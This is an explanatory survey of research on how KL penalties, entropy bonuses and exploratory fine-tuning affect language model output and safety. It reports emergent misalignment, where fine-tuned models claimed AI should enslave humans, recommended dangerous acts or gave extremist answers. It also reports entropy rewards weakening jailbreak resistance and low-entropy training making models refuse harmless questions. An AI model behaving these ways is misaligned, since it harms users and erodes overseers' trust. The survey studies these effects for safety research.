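The probabilities become 0.004 for the conventional answer, 0.905 for the bacterium and 0.091 for the poisoning plot. The bacterium has risen from 1 answer in 100 to 9 in 10, but the poisoning plot has also risen, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 11. The odds between them are still 10 to 1 because both get the same reward. Lowering both weights further would remove what is left of the conventional answer without changing those odds.

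If the fringe answer scores −1 instead, its probability falls to about 2 in 10 billion, and the probability of the bacterium answer rises to 0.996.

| Setting | Conventional | Unusual, sound | Fringe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.989 | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Equal rewards, β/α = 0.5 | 0.883 | 0.089 | 0.028 |
| α = β = 0.1, both unusual answers earn 1 | 0.004 | 0.905 | 0.091 |
| α = β = 0.1, fringe answer earns −1 | 0.004 | 0.996 | 0.0000000002 |
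| α = 0.2, β = 0.1, both unusual answers earn 1 | 0.048 | 0.723 | 0.229 |
| α = 0.2, β = 0.1, fringe answer earns −1 | 0.063 | 0.937 | 0.00001 |

The last two rows combine a reward with extra entropy. The formula divides every reward by α, so a larger α weakens the effect of every reward, including penalties. Doubling α raises the fringe answer's probability from 9% to 23% when the reward favours it, and from 1 in 5 billion to about 1 in 74,000 when the reward penalises it.

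Of the two usual ways to loosen a model's preference, lowering the KL penalty gives the reward more influence over what the model writes, while adding entropy gives it less.

Giving the reward more control doesn't necessarily increase variety. In the fourth row, the model gives one answer 99.6% of the time, while the reference model gave a different answer almost as often. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that such narrowing is often built into the objective. Under common settings, such as a weak penalty, the ideal policy concentrates its probability on few answers, so better optimisation wouldn't restore the variety.

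### Telling the two unusual answers apart

The rewards in the example are larger than they need to be. Suppose the rewards are 0 for the conventional answer, 0.23 for the bacterium and −0.23 for the plot, with both weights at 0.1. The probabilities become 0.908, 0.092 and 0.0001, respectively. The bacterium's probability rises about ninefold, as it did with flattening, but the plot's falls to less than a tenth of its original value, whereas flattening raised it 28-fold.

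*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* gives a general method. Training with a KL penalty leads exactly to the desired distribution if the reward has the right size for each output and is positive for outputs the reference model produces too rarely and negative for those it produces too often. The hard part of setting this reward is knowing which rare outputs should be more common.

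A reward for novelty alone can't separate the bacterium answer from the plot answer, since the plot is at least as novel. Expert approval might not separate them either. In 1983 many gastroenterologists would have marked both answers wrong, and a reward based on their marks would have suppressed both. A proof checker avoids this problem because it tests the argument regardless of its popularity, but questions about medicine, history or politics rarely have a comparable test.

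Even a very accurate reward can let fringe text through. Suppose it correctly gives −1 to 99% of fringe text but wrongly gives the other 1% a score of 1, as if it were sound. The correctly scored text almost disappears. The wrongly scored text starts with a probability of 0.00001 and grows about a hundredfold, as in the bacterium example, to 0.001. The model would then produce as much fringe text as the reference model did, nearly all of it text that the reward scores wrongly.

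Large reward errors are worse. Suppose the reference model would write a certain bizarre text once in a billion times, and the reward model mistakenly scores it 3. That text would make up 98% of the ideal policy's output. The KL penalty can't prevent this because it grows only with the logarithm of the change in probability. With β at 0.1, the penalty for making a one-in-a-billion text certain is 0.1 × ln(1,000,000,000), or about 2.1 units of reward, which is less than the mistaken score. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues more generally that a KL penalty does not protect against heavy-tailed reward errors, meaning errors whose extreme values are rare but not rare enough to ignore.

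### What the KL penalty protects

Whether a strong KL penalty is the safe choice depends on the reward. The next table gives the fringe answer's probability under a weak and a strong penalty. The reward is 1 for the bacterium and 0 for the conventional answer throughout.

| Reward for the fringe answer | α = β = 0.1 | α = β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.091 | 0.0027 |
| −1 | 0.0000000002 | 0.00036 |

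Compared with the weaker penalty, the stronger one makes the fringe answer about 34 times rarer when the reward wrongly favours that answer, but nearly two million times more common when the reward correctly penalises it. The increase occurs because the stronger penalty holds the model close to a reference model that already wrote such text.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that an answer can never gain probability if the reference model gives it a probability of exactly zero, so the penalty protects completely against such answers. But an ordinary language model gives hardly any text a probability of exactly zero.

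*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that every answer the reference model can produce keeps some probability after training with a KL penalty. The paper presents this as a guarantee against the model collapsing onto a single answer, but it also means that this training can't fully remove any conspiracy theories the reference model can produce.

Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025) generalize from this in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, arguing informally that any KL penalty forces a tradeoff between a model's return (its average reward minus the penalty) and the probability of bad outputs. If the reference model sometimes produces bad outputs, so does the policy with the highest possible return. Any policy that produces fewer of them must therefore have a lower return.

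The argument establishes that the tradeoff exists, but not that it is large. In the strong-penalty case above, where the fringe answer earns −1, removing that answer entirely would lower the return by only 0.0004. In the weak-penalty case, where it earns 1, removing it would lower the return by about 0.01. A developer who could identify the fringe answer would gladly accept either loss, but ordinary training does not reward removing it.

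The penalty also holds back good rare answers. For the model to give the bacterium answer as often as the conventional one, the bacterium answer needs a reward about 0.46 higher when both weights are 0.1, and 4.6 higher when both are 1. *SAGE* (2026) describes this problem in models that learn from checkable answers, where unusual lines of reasoning can stay suppressed even when they are rewarded, because training multiplies a very small starting probability.

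A small KL divergence from the reference model limits how much a model's safety can change, but it doesn't correct faults the reference model already had.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, argue on theoretical grounds that keeping a capable system trained by reinforcement learning close to a reference model doesn't reliably control it when the reference model only predicts what a trusted person would do. They considered the systems of 2024 too weak to show this failure precisely, though their fine-tuning experiment suggested that it could matter in practice. They propose replacing the rule in the title with "Don't do anything I mightn't do", which is meant to avoid the problem.

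### Where real training departs from the formula

The formula describes the result of perfect training, which real training may never reach. A model learns mainly from the answers it writes during training. If it writes five answers to the ulcer question, there is a 95% chance that none of them mentions the bacterium, in which case the reward can't reinforce that answer.

Training can also miss bad answers that the model rarely writes. Zhao and colleagues trained DistilGPT2, a very small model, to complete "This man is a" with up to two tokens, using a toxicity classifier as the reward. The outputs were short enough for them to calculate the exact probability that a completion contained a word from their list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning reduced this probability quickly at first and then hardly at all, because the model had almost stopped writing the completions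 that training needed to penalise.

Zhao and colleagues then trained a second model to find low-scoring completions, so that training could keep reducing their probability. Bad completions became much rarer, with almost no loss of average reward. The results were similar but less clear-cut for models of 135 million and 1 billion parameters, which are still small. The remaining failures matter at scale, because a model that fails once in a million answers will fail about a thousand times in a billion.

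The derivation also assumes that the model can represent any probability distribution over answers. A real network can't, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this makes a weak penalty risky. The ideal policy might include every valid answer in its original proportions. If the network can't represent that policy, a small β makes any gain in validity outweigh any loss of closeness to the original model, so training tends toward a few answers that are almost certainly valid. The paper presents this as a qualitative prediction.

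The software may not apply the penalty that its developers wrote down. Computing the exact KL divergence would require a sum over every possible text, so programs estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) examined two common estimators. Developers can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. In the standard setting, where the model learns from its own fresh answers, only one of these four combinations pushed the model in the right direction on average.

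Another combination had an average effect of zero, so it did not consistently pull the model toward the reference model, whatever the value of β. The version popularised by GRPO, a widely used training algorithm, was stable but did not optimise the stated objective. Shah and colleagues fine-tuned two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and the correct combination gave better results on mathematics and on science questions outside the training material. Two developers who both report a β of 0.1 may therefore have applied quite different penalties.

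Finally, the formula treats every prompt separately, so rewarding the answer that a bacterium causes ulcers would change only the model's answers about ulcers. In a real network, the same parameters produce all the answers, so rewarding answers that contradict the textbook on ulcers could also change what the model writes about vaccines.

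## Does reinforcement learning that favours exploration make a model less safe?

Developers have a strong reason to encourage exploration in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. They train these models on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and coding problems, using a method called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. A correct answer earns a reward, and the reward usually doesn't depend on safety. The training could still change how a model replies to dangerous requests, because the same parameters produce all of its answers.

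### Why reasoning models stop exploring

In GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to each problem and a program scores them. The algorithm then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those that score below it less likely.

Suppose two methods solve a problem equally well. The model uses the first in 80% of its answers and the second in 10%, and the remaining 10% are wrong. In a group of ten answers, training reinforces the first method about eight times and the second about once. The gap grows with each round until the model hardly ever tries the second method. Researchers call this loss of variety entropy collapse.

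Low variety also slows learning. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing from that group. Kakkar, Dhir and colleagues (2026) had this problem in *RETOOLSQL* when they trained Google's Gemma 4 31B to turn questions into database queries. Of the 192 groups they tried at each step, typically no more than 15 contained answers with different scores.

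The results also suggest that reinforcement learning mostly improves a model's choice among answers it could already find. The training raised the accuracy of the model's most likely answer from 71.2% to 73.7%, but the share of questions the model solved at least once in sixteen attempts barely changed, from 76.9% to 77.2%. Supervised fine-tuning, which included worked solutions to questions the model had always failed, raised that share to 81.3%.

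Entropy collapse can also make a model's confidence less informative. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) trained a small Qwen3 model on mathematics. Early in training, it gave higher probabilities to its correct answers than to its wrong ones, but this difference eventually disappeared.

### Keeping rare answers in play

GRPO normally limits how much each update can change a token's probability. With a typical limit of 20%, the training objective stops rewarding increases beyond 1.2% for a token that starts at 1%, while a token at 50% can rise to 60%. This makes it hard for rare tokens to become likely.

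Developers can raise the upper limit and leave the lower one alone. Rastogi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Magistral* when training Mistral's first reasoning models. They set the upper limit between 26% and 28% for most of their work, and at 30% for a smaller model whose answers had become less varied. Ten updates at the limit would raise a token's probability from 1% to about 6% with a 20% limit, or to about 12% with a 28% limit. The higher limit gives more room to grow only to tokens in answers that score well, whereas a higher temperature makes all rare tokens more likely.

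Rastogi and colleagues also tried an entropy bonus, a direct reward for entropy, but found it unstable. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter model on mathematics, entropy fell despite the bonus. When they added coding problems and kept the bonus at the same strength, entropy rose out of control. A higher clipping limit worked better in both cases. Instructing the model to be "as casual and as long as you want" also increased entropy.

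A curiosity bonus rewards individual answers that the model finds improbable. Dai and colleagues define the surprise $B$ of an answer as the average negative logarithm of its token probabilities. If $r$ is the ordinary reward, the new reward is

$$\tilde r=r+\omega_t\,\min\!\left(\frac{|r|}{\kappa},\;\alpha B\right)$$

Here α scales the surprise, κ caps the bonus relative to the ordinary reward, and $\omega_t$ sets the weight of the bonus at training step $t$. For example, the ordinary reward might be 1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one, with κ set to 2 and $\omega_t$ to 1. The bonus for surprise can then raise the total reward to at most 1.5 for a right answer and −0.5 for a wrong one.

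The cap stops the bonus for surprise from turning a wrong answer's penalty into a reward, but a surprising mistake can still get a smaller penalty than a familiar one. The method also relies on a checker to identify mistakes, so if a rater wrongly approved a conspiracy theory, the bonus would increase its reward.

Dai and colleagues tested different ways of reducing the bonus during training. The average score on four mathematics tests was 48.2 both without a bonus and with one that never faded. It was 50.6 when the bonus stayed strong early in training and then dropped sharply, and 48.7 and 49.7 with gentler reductions. Early exploration therefore seems to help most if the model later has time to settle on what works. The differences are small and come from one model tested only on mathematics.

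### How a KL penalty can preserve exploration

Rastogi and colleagues removed the KL penalty. They argued that the model moves far from the reference model in this kind of training anyway, and that keeping a second copy of the model in memory to calculate the penalty wasn't worth the extra compute. They also found that the penalty mainly hindered training.

Kakkar and colleagues got a different result with Gemma 4 E4B, a smaller relative of their main model. They compared a run with no KL penalty to one with a β of 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that.

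Without the penalty, entropy fell from 0.40 to 0.10, collapsing within the first 40 steps, and accuracy stalled. With the penalty, entropy fell only to 0.20 and the model was still improving after step 100. Its most likely answers were also 2.09 percentage points more accurate at the end.

The penalty can preserve variety because the reference model keeps its original entropy, which was 0.40 here. Gemma 4 31B started at only 0.17, so its penalty had less variety to preserve.

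The two teams used different models and tasks, and one comparison of two runs can't establish how often an early penalty helps. But that comparison, like the Codenames results, shows that a model trained without the penalty can become less varied.

Training without the penalty left some unrewarded abilities intact. Magistral Medium's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 26.8% to 73.6%, and its scores for following instructions and using software tools rose slightly. However, in early experiments the models often mixed English, Chinese and Russian words in the same answer, so Rastogi and colleagues added a small reward for keeping to one language. They report no safety tests, so it is unclear whether refusals changed.

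### When a reward leaves safety unchanged

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, worked out when a reward for correct answers should leave safety unchanged. They treat a model as first choosing a path (a general pattern of response) and then the words. Each path $R$ has a probability of success, $g(R)$, and a probability of being safe, $s(R)$. They assume that training changes how often the model takes each path, but not $g(R)$ or $s(R)$.

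With a KL penalty, the formula for the best policy multiplies each path's original probability by a weight, $w(R)=\exp(g(R)/\beta)$, and then rescales the results to add up to 1. The average safety after training is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]=\frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s\,w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

Covariance measures how two quantities vary together. It is positive if safer paths tend to have larger weights, negative if they tend to have smaller ones, and zero if safety and weight are independent. By definition, $\mathbb{E}[s\,w]=\mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[w]+\mathrm{Cov}(s,w)$. Substituting this into the formula and subtracting the original average safety gives

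$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[s]-\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s,w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w]}$$

Cho and colleagues present the size of the right-hand side as an upper bound on the change in safety, but their proof shows the two sides are equal. If success and safety are independent, the covariance is zero and average safety stays the same.

Suppose a model writes jokes about immigration, and 90% of them are harmless. Half the jokes are limericks, which earn a reward of 1, and the rest earn 0. If limericks are harmless as often as the other jokes, 90% of the jokes will still be harmless after training.

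Now suppose the reward is for being provocative. Provocative jokes are harmless 80% of the time and the others always are, so the average is again 90%. With β at 0.1, the ideal model writes almost only provocative jokes, and the harmless share falls to 80%. With β at 1, provocative jokes make up 73% of the output, so the harmless share falls only to about 85%.

Cho and colleagues also derive a limit on the change when success and safety aren't independent. It equals the square root of the chi-squared divergence, another measure of the distance between two probability distributions. In the joke example with β at 0.1, the actual change is only 10 percentage points, but the limit is 100, which is too large to be reassuring.

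The theorem also requires a KL penalty, which Magistral's training didn't have. Without one, a model that always gives correct and safe answers scores the same as one that always gives correct but unsafe answers, so the outcome depends on the details of training.

Like the formula it builds on, the theorem treats each prompt separately. It therefore predicts that if the model gets no reward for its answers to a request for hate speech, those answers won't change. That prediction needs testing on real networks.

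### Safety tests on eight reasoning models

Cho and colleagues compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5 models they were trained from. Six had been trained on mathematics or coding through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The other two, OpenThinker and s1.1, had been trained through supervised fine-tuning on worked solutions.

The researchers gave the models 1,418 unsafe or controversial prompts from five collections. One classifier judged whether each response was harmful, and another scored its harmfulness from 0 to 4. The table gives the percentage of harmful responses before and after training for the largest collection and for the one about hate speech.

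| Original model | Training | 1,000 varied harmful requests | 178 hate-speech requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics | 26.1 → 28.2 | 15.7 → 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics (GRPO) | 62.6 → 52.6 | 41.6 → 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement, mathematics (REINFORCE++) | 62.6 → 38.0 | 41.6 → 34.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, coding | 14.3 → 14.9 | 10.1 → 10.3 |
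| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 14.3 → 17.1 | 10.1 → 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement, mathematics | 9.9 → 15.7 | 6.7 → 6.7 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker) | 9.9 → 27.5 | 6.7 → 5.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1) | 9.9 → 50.3 | 6.7 → 20.2 |

Across all five collections, the rate of harmful responses fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after reinforcement learning and rose by 24.8 points after supervised fine-tuning. Cho and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards can improve reasoning without weakening safety.

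The average improvement from reinforcement learning comes mostly from the two models based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which originally gave harmful responses to more than 60% of the varied requests. Among the other four models, the harmful rate rose by about 2 percentage points on average. The 32-billion-parameter model's increase from 9.9% to 15.7% is unlikely to be due to chance, though its rate for hate speech didn't change.

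The comparison with supervised fine-tuning isn't entirely fair either, because the supervised models improved much more. Their scores on AIME 2024 rose from 13.3% to 60.0% and 53.3%, while the 32-billion-parameter model that used reinforcement learning reached 16.7%. Smaller changes in ability may come with smaller changes in safety. However, reinforcement learning raised one Qwen2.5-Math-7B model's accuracy on school mathematics from 65.6% to 90.2%, and that model became less harmful overall.

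Given these results, some kinds of reinforcement learning for reasoning probably don't badly damage refusals. Other kinds may still be harmful, since Cho and colleagues cite earlier reports that reinforcement learning weakened models' safety.

The experiments also provide little evidence about exploration during training. Cho and colleagues compared training algorithms, model sizes and subjects, but not different entropy bonuses, clipping limits or curiosity bonuses. They also varied the sampling temperature of the 32-billion-parameter model after training, and its responses became no more harmful as the temperature rose from 0.6 to 1.0, which is a fairly narrow range.

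None of these studies trained copies of one model with different amounts of exploration and then counted the conspiratorial and extremist text each copy wrote, which would be a direct test.

### When the reward favours unusual answers

A mathematics reward can be largely unrelated to safety because a correct solution to an equation rarely harms anyone. But a reward for provocation will tend to favour less safe answers unless a separate check penalises insults to groups, since such insults are one of the easiest ways to provoke people. Even a reward for a pleasant style, such as the one OpenAI used to make a model more playful, could favour unsafe answers if the people or models scoring them rate them as more entertaining.

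Rewarding novelty can conflict with safety, even when nobody intends to reward provocative answers. Safety training teaches a model to refuse harmful requests in a few standard ways, so its refusals are highly predictable. A reward for unpredictable answers therefore tends to discourage refusals.

*Safety Instincts* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared the entropy of safe and harmful responses from four instruction-tuned models under 1,000 jailbreak attempts. A jailbreak is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, for instance by presenting a request for a phishing email as research for a film. Entropy, averaged over the tokens of a response, was higher for harmful responses in all four models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the average was 1.16 for harmful responses and 0.48 for safe ones.

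Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, with those same entropies. If training rewards entropy, complying gets 0.68 more reward than refusing. The ideal model then complies 18% of the time with β at 1, and 99% of the time with β at 0.1. Success and safety are far from independent here, because the reward is highest for the responses that safety training made rare.

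Shen and colleagues rewarded low entropy, which discourages exploration, so that the model would learn to favour its most confident responses, which were mostly refusals. As a check, they also rewarded other models for high-entropy responses. They gave a further set of models random rewards.

They tested the models on 100 harmful requests disguised using 20 kinds of jailbreak. The table gives the percentage of attacks each model resisted.

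| Reward in training | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 84.3 | 84.7 |
| High entropy | 72.1 | 76.3 |
| Random | 85.2 | 84.9 |
| Low entropy | 99.1 | 98.7 |

Rewarding high entropy raised the share of successful attacks on the Llama model from 15.7% to 27.9%. Random rewards made little difference, so the fall in safety came from the entropy reward rather than from further training alone. This is the closest of these experiments to a direct test of whether rewarding exploration weakens safety, and the result suggests that it can.

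But the experiment used a crude form of exploration. Shen and colleagues rewarded entropy without checking whether the responses were any good. They also trained the models on prompts from a safety dataset, so the reward directly affected their replies to sensitive requests. A curiosity bonus for correct solutions to mathematics problems would affect those replies only indirectly, and perhaps much less.

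The high-entropy reward also made the models less capable. The Llama model's mathematics score fell from 49.0 to 45.3, and the Qwen model's fell from 66.3 to 56.2. Some of the apparent loss of safety could come from garbled responses, since one detection method recognised refusals by their opening words, such as "I'm sorry".

The 100 requests included disinformation, harassment or discrimination, hacking, fraud and physical harm. Shen and colleagues don't give separate results for these categories in their comparison of rewards. A model that became more likely to write malware would lower the overall score just as much as one that became more likely to write propaganda. The test also doesn't cover conspiracy theories that a model might introduce when answering an ordinary question.

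The low-entropy reward also had drawbacks. With continued training, the models sometimes refused harmless questions, which a test of resistance to attacks doesn't penalise. The reward also did little to improve recognition of hate speech. The Llama model's score rose only from 53.1 to 53.7 on ToxiGen, which tests whether models can detect implicit hostility toward groups.

Shen and colleagues also varied the KL penalty while rewarding low entropy:

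| Strength of penalty (β) | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% |

As in the ulcer example, the strongest penalty limited the benefit of a reward that improved safety. The weakest penalty gave the largest improvement in safety but reduced a general reasoning score by 5.6 points. Shen and colleagues don't report the same comparison for the high-entropy reward, where a stronger penalty would probably protect safety.

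Rewarding low entropy made these models safer because earlier training had taught them to refuse harmful requests. In the earlier example of a model fine-tuned on flat-earth essays, the same reward would reinforce the flat-earth claims.

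## Can harmless but unconventional training text lead to extremist output?

A model fine-tuned on flat-earth essays might also start to make false claims about vaccines, because the same parameters produce all of its answers. Researchers have found several cases in which a small dataset about one subject made a model's answers about unrelated subjects harmful or extreme. In some of those datasets, no single example looks harmful.

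These experiments vary the training text but not the KL penalty or reward entropy, so their results apply most directly to exploratory fine-tuning that uses unconventional text.

### Insecure code

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models, on 6,000 programming exchanges. In each, a user asked for code, such as a function that copies a file, and the answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. After training, the model wrote insecure code in more than 80% of its answers to similar requests.

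Fine-tuning also changed the model's answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world and how to make money quickly. On a selected set of these questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers intended. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers. The fine-tuned model's answers included claims that AI should enslave humans and recommendations of illegal or dangerous acts. Emergent misalignment is broadly harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow dataset.

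Betley and colleagues trained two comparison models to narrow down the cause. They trained the first on the same requests but with secure code, and it gave no misaligned answers. They trained the second on the same insecure code, but changed the requests so that users gave a legitimate reason for wanting it, such as a computer security class. That model gave no misaligned answers in the main tests either. Insecure code alone therefore wasn't enough to cause the change, and the apparent intention behind it seems to matter.

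The effect was weaker in some other models. In comments on their work, the researchers reported a rate of about 5% for an open Qwen2.5 coding model and said they couldn't reproduce the effect in GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4o mini.

Insecure code can do damage, so it isn't harmless training text. But Betley and colleagues also found some emergent misalignment after fine-tuning a model only on number sequences. The numbers came from a model told to be "evil and misaligned", and some had bad associations, such as 666. This effect depended more on the format of the test questions than the effect of insecure code did.

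### Unpopular tastes

Woodruff (2025), in *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, started from the observation that models with emergent misalignment, when asked about music, visual art or atmosphere, tended to prefer things that most people dislike. To test whether training on unpopular tastes could in turn cause misalignment, Woodruff fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on examples in which a user asked an open question about aesthetics and the answer named an unpopular preference.

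The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the questions from the insecure-code study. Nothing in its training data was harmful, and none of the training answers disobeyed or misled the user.

For comparison, Woodruff trained a model on popular tastes, expressed in the same contexts and just as strongly, and it gave notably fewer misaligned answers. Unpopular tastes still had an effect when the training answers expressed them mildly and explained them at length. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Woodruff concludes that the models became misaligned because the tastes were unpopular.

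Woodruff picked some preferences that misaligned models had expressed and asked Claude Sonnet 4 to generate more, so unpopular tastes from another source might have a weaker effect.

One reader of Woodruff's note objected that the tests may not distinguish "evil" answers from merely "unpopular" ones. Accordion polka remixes are unpopular, but so are flat-earth theory and selling fake designer handbags. The reader suggested looking for questions where the unpopular answer is better. For example, Claude had argued that "follow your passion" is popular but poor career advice. A model fine-tuned to favor unpopular answers in general should still reject that advice, while one fine-tuned to favor harmful answers should start to recommend it.

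Another reader replied that the usual tests include requests for advice, and that judges mark an answer as misaligned if following it would be objectively dangerous. Dangerous advice is a problem whether or not it is unpopular. But the objection still matters for fringe text, because a model that generally tends to give unpopular answers could produce flat-earth claims without being malicious.

### How much does oddness matter?

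*Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025) describes an informal, one-afternoon experiment. Its author fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano, a very small model, on 200 answers that were correct and harmless but all about excrement. For example, the answer to a question about how a farmer might improve crop yields was to spread manure. The model then answered eight questions from the insecure-code study 200 times each. Harmful answers were rare, but more common than from the original model or a control model trained on ordinary answers to the same questions. One harmful answer encouraged the user to mix household cleaning products.

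Before training, the model also assigned lower probabilities to the excrement answers. Their surprisal averaged about 6 nats per token, compared with about 3 for the ordinary answers. These correspond to typical token probabilities of about 0.25% and 5%. Training reduced both to about 1 nat, so the excrement answers required a larger change to the model. Perhaps training on any sufficiently improbable text would cause some misalignment.

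*Will Non-Dual Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?* (2025), a follow-up, suggests otherwise. It rewrote the same dataset in the language of non-dual spirituality, so that the farmer spreading manure became consciousness fertilising itself. According to a comment its author left on the original post, the starting surprise was about 7 nats. The rewritten answers were therefore even less probable than the originals, but they led to notably fewer misaligned outputs.

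The kind of unusual text seems to matter as well as how unusual it is. *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports that training on swearing also causes misalignment, but of a different kind. These are small experiments by individuals, and the differences between datasets could partly reflect chance or the choice of questions.

### Economics answers and extreme politics

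The most detailed evidence about harmless-looking text comes from Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on datasets of 50 to 200 questions and answers. Apart from one deliberately false dataset about food safety, the answers were factually defensible and contained no slurs or conspiracy theories.

The main experiment used 200 questions about economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer. One question is what a government should tax. The right-leaning answer is to tax consumption, because taxes on capital discourage investment. The left-leaning answer is to tax capital and wealth, because they belong mostly to the rich. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness. All three are written in dry academic prose, and an economics student could hear any of them in a seminar.

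Two other datasets contained answers to 100 questions about music. In one, the answers expressed the outlook of a conservative, working-class American and a preference for country music. In the other, they expressed a progressive outlook and a preference for hip-hop, pop and indie music.

Graham and colleagues then tested the models on 85 prompts about right-wing extremism, such as race science and white nationalism, and 85 about left-wing extremism, such as denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. GPT-4.1 scored each answer from 0 (no extreme content) to 1 (fully extreme).

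Many of these prompts push the model toward an extreme answer, for example by treating a bigoted claim as common ground. So Graham and colleagues also asked eight open questions of the form "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The last column of the table gives the percentage of those answers that the judge considered extreme.

| Training text | Right-wing prompts | Left-wing prompts | Open questions |
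|---|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0% |
| Economics, right-leaning | 0.28 | 0.31 | 28% |
| Economics, left-leaning | 0.17 | 0.37 | 1% |
| Economics, balanced | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0% |
| Music, right-leaning | 0.65 | 0.30 | 51% |
| Music, left-leaning | 0.28 | 0.40 | 6% |

The model trained on right-leaning economics gave extreme answers to the open questions 28% of the time on average, although its training text never mentioned most of their subjects. The rate ranged from 0% for gay marriage and for women in leadership to 70% for Jewish people. The average is imprecise because there were only eight questions, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 7% to 48%.

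All eight open questions concern ethnicity, immigration, gender or sexuality, which are common subjects of right-wing extremism, and none is about, for example, landlords or billionaires. This may be partly why the left-leaning models seem much safer on these questions. An appendix to the paper gives their rate as 0%, though its detailed results show 1% for economics and 6% for music. On the left-wing prompts, both left-leaning models scored higher than their right-leaning counterparts.

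### What the extreme answers contained

Some of the answers come close to extremist text or meet its definition. Models trained on right-leaning text repeated antisemitic claims about power or attributed differences between ethnic groups to heredity. When asked to make the best case for violent revolution, the model trained on left-leaning economics argued that serious redistribution usually requires violence or the threat of it. A model trained on practical right-leaning finance answers treated the *Protocols of the Elders of Zion*, an antisemitic forgery, as if it contained some insight.

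But Graham and colleagues' published examples of extreme output also include an argument that low-skilled immigration lowers wages and costs the government money. Economists disagree about this, and the argument neither promotes violence nor dehumanises anyone, so the 28% is not the share of answers that were extremist.

The model trained on balanced economics answers scored 0.28 on the right-wing prompts, the same as the model trained on right-leaning answers. The two differed in a later run with five answers per prompt. After reversing that run's scale to match the first, the scores were 0.14 for the original model, 0.29 for the balanced one and 0.40 for the right-leaning one. More than half of the right-leaning model's increase over the original therefore also occurred after training on text that took no side. Perhaps the academic style made the model more likely to discuss a bigoted premise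 than to reject it.

The balanced model gave no extreme answers to the open questions, so the political slant of the training text seems to matter more when the user doesn't suggest an extreme view.

Tone mattered too. Graham and colleagues rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual conversational style and kept their content the same. The share of extreme answers to open questions fell from 28% to 2%, though the score on the right-wing prompts hardly changed. But the same rewriting raised the share from 7% to 12% for a set of answers that took a snobbish view of classical music.

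### A modest average shift

Graham and colleagues also measured each model's political lean on ten subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. On a scale from 0 (right) to 1 (left), training on right-leaning economics moved the average 0.19 to the right, and training on left-leaning economics moved it 0.17 to the left. Answers about neutral hobbies, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely changed.

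An AI judge could have political leanings, so they also used 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys, which don't need a judge. The original model's answers were closer to those of Democrats than to those of Republicans by 0.047 on a similarity scale. After training on right-leaning economics, the gap shrank to 0.008, so the model ended up about equally close to both parties rather than at an extreme.

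The same model gave extreme answers to more than a quarter of the open questions. A developer who checked only its average political lean would miss this.

Part of the shift may come from associations between words. Some of the models trained on left-leaning text were also more likely to choose "left" at a fork in the road. They chose "right" 36 to 38% of the time, compared with about 45% for the original model.

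Models trained on right-leaning text moved slightly the other way and chose "right" 47 to 49% of the time. Choices between east and west, which have no political meaning, didn't change.

The political shift was smaller in Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. By the judge's scores, training on right-leaning economics moved it 0.04 to the right, while training on balanced economics moved it further, by 0.06. When the model had to choose between a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer, right-leaning economics had the larger effect, as expected. The model chose the left-leaning answer 39% of the time before training, 32% after balanced economics and 21% after right-leaning economics.

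### Examples in a prompt

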